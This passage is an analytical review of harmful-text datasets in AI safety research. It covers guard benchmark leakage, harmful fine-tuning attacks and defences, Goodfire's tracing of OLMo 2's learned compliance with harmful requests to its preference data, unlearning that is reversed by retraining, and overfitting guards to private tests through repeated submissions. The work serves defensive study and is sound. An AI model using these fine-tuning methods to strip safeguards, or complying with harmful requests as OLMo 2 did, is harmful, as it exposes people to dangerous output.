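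Ji and colleagues mention a 9:1 split for training their scoring models but don't explain how they drew it. Lenin and colleagues tested their guard on a commonly used set of 3,021 BeaverTails pairs, which is a tenth of the smaller version's 30,207 pairs, rounded to the nearest pair. Prompts have different numbers of answers, so a random draw of whole prompts would give exactly that number only by luck. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the pairs were drawn individually. Anyone who downloads the training and test files can settle the question by counting the prompts that appear in both.

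Prompts that appear in both the training and test sets can inflate a guard's score, because the guard can learn which prompts usually get harmful answers. In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of the answers are unsafe for half of the prompts and 30% for the other half, which gives 55% overall, as in BeaverTails. A guard that memorized which half each prompt belonged to and ignored the answers would be right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for labelling everything unsafe. Memorization wouldn't help on new prompts, but a test set that reuses training prompts wouldn't show this.

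The basic remedy is to keep all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split. This doesn't catch reworded prompts, which are common because people who try to provoke a chatbot return to the same few ideas. In AdvBench, a popular list of harmful instructions, more than 70% of the items score above 0.9 for similarity to another item, and more than 11% score above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical. A careful builder therefore groups similar prompts before splitting the data and keeps each group on one side.

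### Guards trained on dozens of datasets

Merged training sets make leakage harder to rule out. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 55 public datasets into GuardSet, a collection of about 208,000 requests for training and testing a guard. The training part includes 5,827 items from PKU-SafeRLHF and 2,598 from Aegis 2.0. It also includes items from several sets that other researchers normally use as tests, including 313 from StrongREJECT and 665 from JailbreakBench.

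To limit contamination, GuardSet takes some of its test sets from datasets that it left out of training. Where it used a dataset for both, it took the training items from that dataset's training split and the test items from its test split. How well this protects GuardSet's own results depends on how well the original builders split their data, and it can't detect prompts that two datasets share. JailbreakBench, for example, borrowed some of its prompts from older benchmarks.

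The bigger risk is to later comparisons, because anyone who tests this guard on StrongREJECT will be testing it on its training data. Readers can easily discover this from the paper's list of datasets, but when a company doesn't publish such a list, outsiders can only guess whether the training and test data overlap.

Newly generated text avoids most of these problems if the prompts are also new. Fresh answers to WildGuard's prompts, such as those Garg and colleagues collected, would still give an advantage to a guard trained on those prompts. A guard may also have an advantage on text from its own model family, a possibility BELLS-O raises for Ministral.

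### One dataset for the defence, the attack and the score

Contamination is harder to avoid in research on harmful fine-tuning because each experiment needs harmful text for three purposes. The defender uses one set to train the model to resist the attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model on another, and researchers use a third set of prompts to measure the damage.

In their main experiment, Rosati and colleagues used one set of 18,106 BeaverTails samples for both the defence and the attack, so the defender had already trained on the attacker's samples. They call this the best case for the defender. The classifier that scored the damage was also trained on BeaverTails, but they tested the finished models on prompts that neither side had used.

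They also checked how much the overlap mattered. In one experiment, they trained the defence on 5,000 random samples and attacked with 5,000 others. At the middle of three attack strengths, the harmfulness score was 0.12, against 0.76 for a model without the defence. The main experiment, with 10,000 shared samples, gave 0.13 at the same strength. Withholding whole categories of harm from the defender also made little difference. Because the team split the samples at random, some of the "unseen" ones may have shared prompts with the defence data, but there is no sign that the defence depended on memorising individual answers.

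However, the result depended heavily on where the text came from. When the team attacked a defended model with 100 BeaverTails samples, the score reached only 0.06. With questions from a different collection, HEx-PHI, an attack of the same size and length reached 0.74. After the team added 230 other HEx-PHI samples to the defence, the same attack reached only 0.01. A real attacker can choose text the defender has never seen, so 0.74 is probably the most informative number in the paper.

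Nguyen and colleagues observed that earlier studies used overlapping data for the defence, the attack and the final test. They credit Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) with pointing this out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For their own study, they built a separate set for each purpose.

| | Rosati and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defence data | BeaverTails | BeaverTails |
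| Attack data | The same samples in the main experiment | Different BeaverTails samples |
| Test prompts | Separate BeaverTails prompts | Separate BeaverTails prompts |
| Judge of the answers | A classifier trained on BeaverTails | The BeaverTails team's guard |
| Result with attack text from elsewhere | The defence failed | The defence held in a mild attack |

Separate samples are better practice, but all three of the newer sets still come from BeaverTails, and so does the judge. Rosati and colleagues' results suggest that this shared origin matters more than shared samples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran an extra test that mixed 100 harmful examples from another source with 900 ordinary ones. Their defended model gave harmful replies to 2.5% to 3% of malicious prompts, depending on the ordinary task, compared with 11% to 16% for a model with standard safety training.

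That is encouraging, but the attack was weak because the attacker had no control over the training settings and nine tenths of the data was harmless. In a separate experiment on pure BeaverTails attacks, the same defence broke down as the attacker trained for longer, with the harmful rate rising from 1% after five passes through the data to 52.5% after 100.

### How OLMo 2 learned to comply

Leakage distorts a measurement, but harmful text that gets into training data by mistake can change the model itself. The best-documented accident of this kind involves OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published copies of the model from before and after preference training, so researchers could compare them.

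In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a model refused certain harmful requests before preference training. Afterwards it often complied if the request also included an instruction about format, such as a word limit, but it still refused without one. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, measured this on 120 real user prompts with 100 replies to each. The effect was stronger in a larger version of the model.

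The preference data consisted of 378,000 pairs of answers written by 20 different models, far too many to read. To find the pairs responsible, Goodfire compared activations from the earlier version of the model:

- For 150 harmful requests on which the two versions differed, the team subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful reply. The average difference, *b*, represents the change in behaviour.
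- For each training pair, the team subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. The difference, *d*, represents what that pair teaches.
- Each pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two, *b* · *d* / (|*b*| |*d*|). It is close to 1 if the pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour and negative if it pushes the model away.

In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. One prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and several others asked for crude or sexual stories. Many prompts contained detailed instructions about tone and format. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the opposite pattern. In one, the preferred answer declined to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The dataset was therefore both too permissive and inconsistent,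 with no obvious rule for when refusal or compliance was preferred.

Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful replies | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None on mathematics, following instructions or needless refusals |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | A small drop in mathematics |
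| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models | 84% | No drop in mathematics |

The first row is good evidence that these pairs caused much of the problem, since removing about 8% of the data eliminated most of the behaviour. Goodfire takes the second row as a sign that the labels were wrong. They may well have been wrong, but swapping them also gives the model up to 30,000 new examples of refusal, which should reduce compliance even if the original labels were defensible. Many people, for example, would see nothing wrong with a poem that mocks a politician. More worryingly, preferences about crude comedy could also affect how the model responds to a request for disinformation.

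Goodfire doesn't establish why the data favoured these answers. A likely reason is that the people or models that ranked them rewarded following instructions, which a refusal doesn't do. The problem in PKU-SafeRLHF was different, since both answers were often harmful. A developer can catch both problems before training by running a guard model over the preferred answers and reading the ones it flags.

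Once Goodfire had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset with it cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for an automated judge. Unlike the judge, the probe requires somebody to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

### How little harmful text it takes

To test how a model responds to small amounts of contamination, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B standard safety training, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Most were school mathematics problems, mixed with a varying share of harmful answers from BeaverTails.

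| Harmful share of the 1,000 examples | Harmful replies to malicious prompts | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 11.4% |
| 25% | 27.9% | 10.5% |

Training on 50 harmful examples made harmful replies five times as common but barely changed the mathematics score, so a developer who checked only mathematics would probably have missed the problem. However, the model went through the data 20 times, and the same 50 examples would probably have much less effect if they appeared once in a large training run.

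Fine-tuning can work with so little text because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Rosati and colleagues trained probes for harmfulness on a model before and after an attack. The probes were no more accurate afterwards, which suggests that the attack taught the model nothing new about harm and only made it use what it had already learned.

BeaverTails is at least clearly marked as harmful, but its responses are ranked for helpfulness without regard to law or morality. Training on those rankings alone will teach a model to comply with harmful requests, much as OLMo 2's preference data did.

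### Keeping released text out of later models

Researchers who publish harmful answers can't recall them. Three precautions reduce the chance that the text ends up in a later model's training data.

*Gated access* requires people to identify themselves and accept terms before they download a file. Waibl and colleagues restrict the BELLS-O answers this way. Gating stops web crawlers, but an approved user can still copy the text into a new dataset that lacks those conditions. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens.

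Withholding the harmful answers altogether is stricter, but other people can often recreate them. The public release of HEx-PHI contains only the questions. Rosati and colleagues needed answers for their experiment, so they generated them with a Llama 2 model they had already made harmful and checked the results by hand, a method that someone who intended to cause harm could also use.

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of random characters that a dataset's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and exclude any document that contains it. The string also helps detect leaks, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce it unless it appeared in the training data.

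Canary strings have a poor record of keeping tests out of training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has carried one since its release, but OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data. In late 2025, testers reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could recite the string. Reciting it shows that the developer didn't exclude every document containing the string, but doesn't prove that the model trained on the tests, since web pages about BIG-bench also quote it. The method also fails if somebody copies the examples without the string, which is easy to do when merging dozens of datasets into one format.

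*Pretraining filters* make the model's developer responsible for removing unwanted documents before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. In 2025, researchers trained open-weight models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

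Removing knowledge after training seems less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues applied a standard "unlearning" method to a model and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Its accuracy was 26%, about chance for four options. After they retrained it on 60 samples of the material the method was meant to remove, accuracy rose to 63%. When they added their own defence, accuracy after retraining was 36%.

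These results matter more for some kinds of harmful text than for others. Filtering can keep a model from learning rare technical facts, so it is most useful against accurate weapons instructions. A capable generator might produce such instructions, but Alpaca-7B almost certainly didn't. Filtering can do much less to stop a model from insulting people or helping with a theft, because ordinary web text already contains everything the model needs for that.

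### Do models need some exposure to harm?

Some researchers object that filtering can go too far, because a model trained on no abusive text may fail to recognise abuse. Longpre and colleagues tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) by pretraining models on differently filtered text. Removing toxic documents made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

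In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues pretrained small models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive web forum. The added text made the models more toxic before any correction, but it also made toxicity easier to distinguish in their activations, so correcting them during text generation worked better. With a moderate share of 4chan text, the corrected models produced less toxic output than corrected models trained on cleaner data.

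The defence by Rosati and colleagues provides weaker support from a later stage of training. It scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful text. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless text less accurately in the defended model, and the model refused slightly more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The probe result comes from an earlier version of the defence, and neither experiment involved filtering.

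This evidence is fairly convincing for abusive language, which a model has to recognise in many forms. It doesn't carry over easily to weapons. A chatbot can learn to refuse a request for a nerve agent without having read a correct recipe, and a developer who wants a guard with more technical knowledge can train one separately and keep it private. The 4chan result also depends on somebody applying the correction. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip it and get the more toxic model.

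### Openness against secrecy

New text that nobody outside the team has seen is the surest protection against leakage, and for dangerous material it may be the only responsible choice. But other researchers can't check results that depend on it.

Rosati and colleagues tried to repeat a published attack that fine-tunes a model on 100 harmful examples. The original examples hadn't been released, so Rosati's team used 100 from BeaverTails and kept the other settings. The harmfulness score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. They suggest that the different data may be the reason, but they couldn't confirm this without the original examples.

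Openness also made several of the corrections described here possible. Goodfire could trace OLMo 2's behaviour to particular training pairs only because the Allen Institute had published the data and the intermediate versions of the model. Researchers could download the BeaverTails splits, so they noticed the overlap. Similar mistakes in a private dataset might never be found.

A team can get some of the benefits of both public and private test sets by generating two sets in the same way, publishing one and keeping the other private. If a guard model scores 90 on the public set and 80 on the private one, leakage is a likely explanation for the gap, as long as the two sets are equally difficult. Outsiders still have to trust the team about the private set, unless an independent organisation holds it and runs the tests.

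Even a private test set becomes less useful the more it is used. A developer who submits many versions of a guard and keeps the highest scorer gradually fits it to the test without reading any of the examples. Testing a commercial guard through its provider's website also sends the provider every item, so secrecy then depends on the provider's promise not to keep the text or train on it.
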